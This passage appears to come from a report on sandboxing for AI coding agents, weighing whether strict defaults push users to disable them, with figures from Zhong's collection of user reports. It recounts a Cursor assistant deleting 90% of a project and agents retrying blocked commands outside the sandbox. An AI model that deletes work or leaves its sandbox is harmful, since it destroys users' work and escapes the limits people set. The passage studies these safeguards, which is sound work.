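A common objection to stricter defaults is that people will turn them off as soon as they get in the way, and may end up with less protection than a milder limit would have given them. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the assistant could remove duplicate files, and the assistant later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong's collection offers some support for this objection. In 41 reports, the sandbox did not suit the work, for example because it blocked tests or builds. The researchers write that repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it entirely. But some of the 41 describe a sandbox that was too loose, so fewer than 41 are evidence that strict limits drive people away.

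The 80 reports in which users had approved everything in advance are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that people get tired of answering prompts, and a sandbox can reduce the number of prompts. In one of Claude Code's sandbox modes, most commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt, so someone tired of prompts has a reason to turn it on.

A limit gets in the way less often when it fits the task. In Zhong's routine tests, Codex completed every task within the project folder without asking the user anything. It also completed every task involving files elsewhere, but it needed the user's response 0.8 times per task on average. The test program responded in the user's place and always agreed, so part of that success depended on Codex leaving the sandbox.

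Organisations can keep people from turning the limits off. OpenAI does not let its own staff run Codex with full access. It adds their usual development folders to the sandbox automatically, allows the network addresses it expects them to need, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This suggests that professional programmers can work within such limits, although OpenAI does not say how much work the limits block.

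How much usefulness individuals lose depends largely on the options a product offers when a command fails. Claude Code users can give the sandbox access to one more folder or address without loosening its other restrictions. They can also turn on a setting, off by default, that stops Claude from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox.
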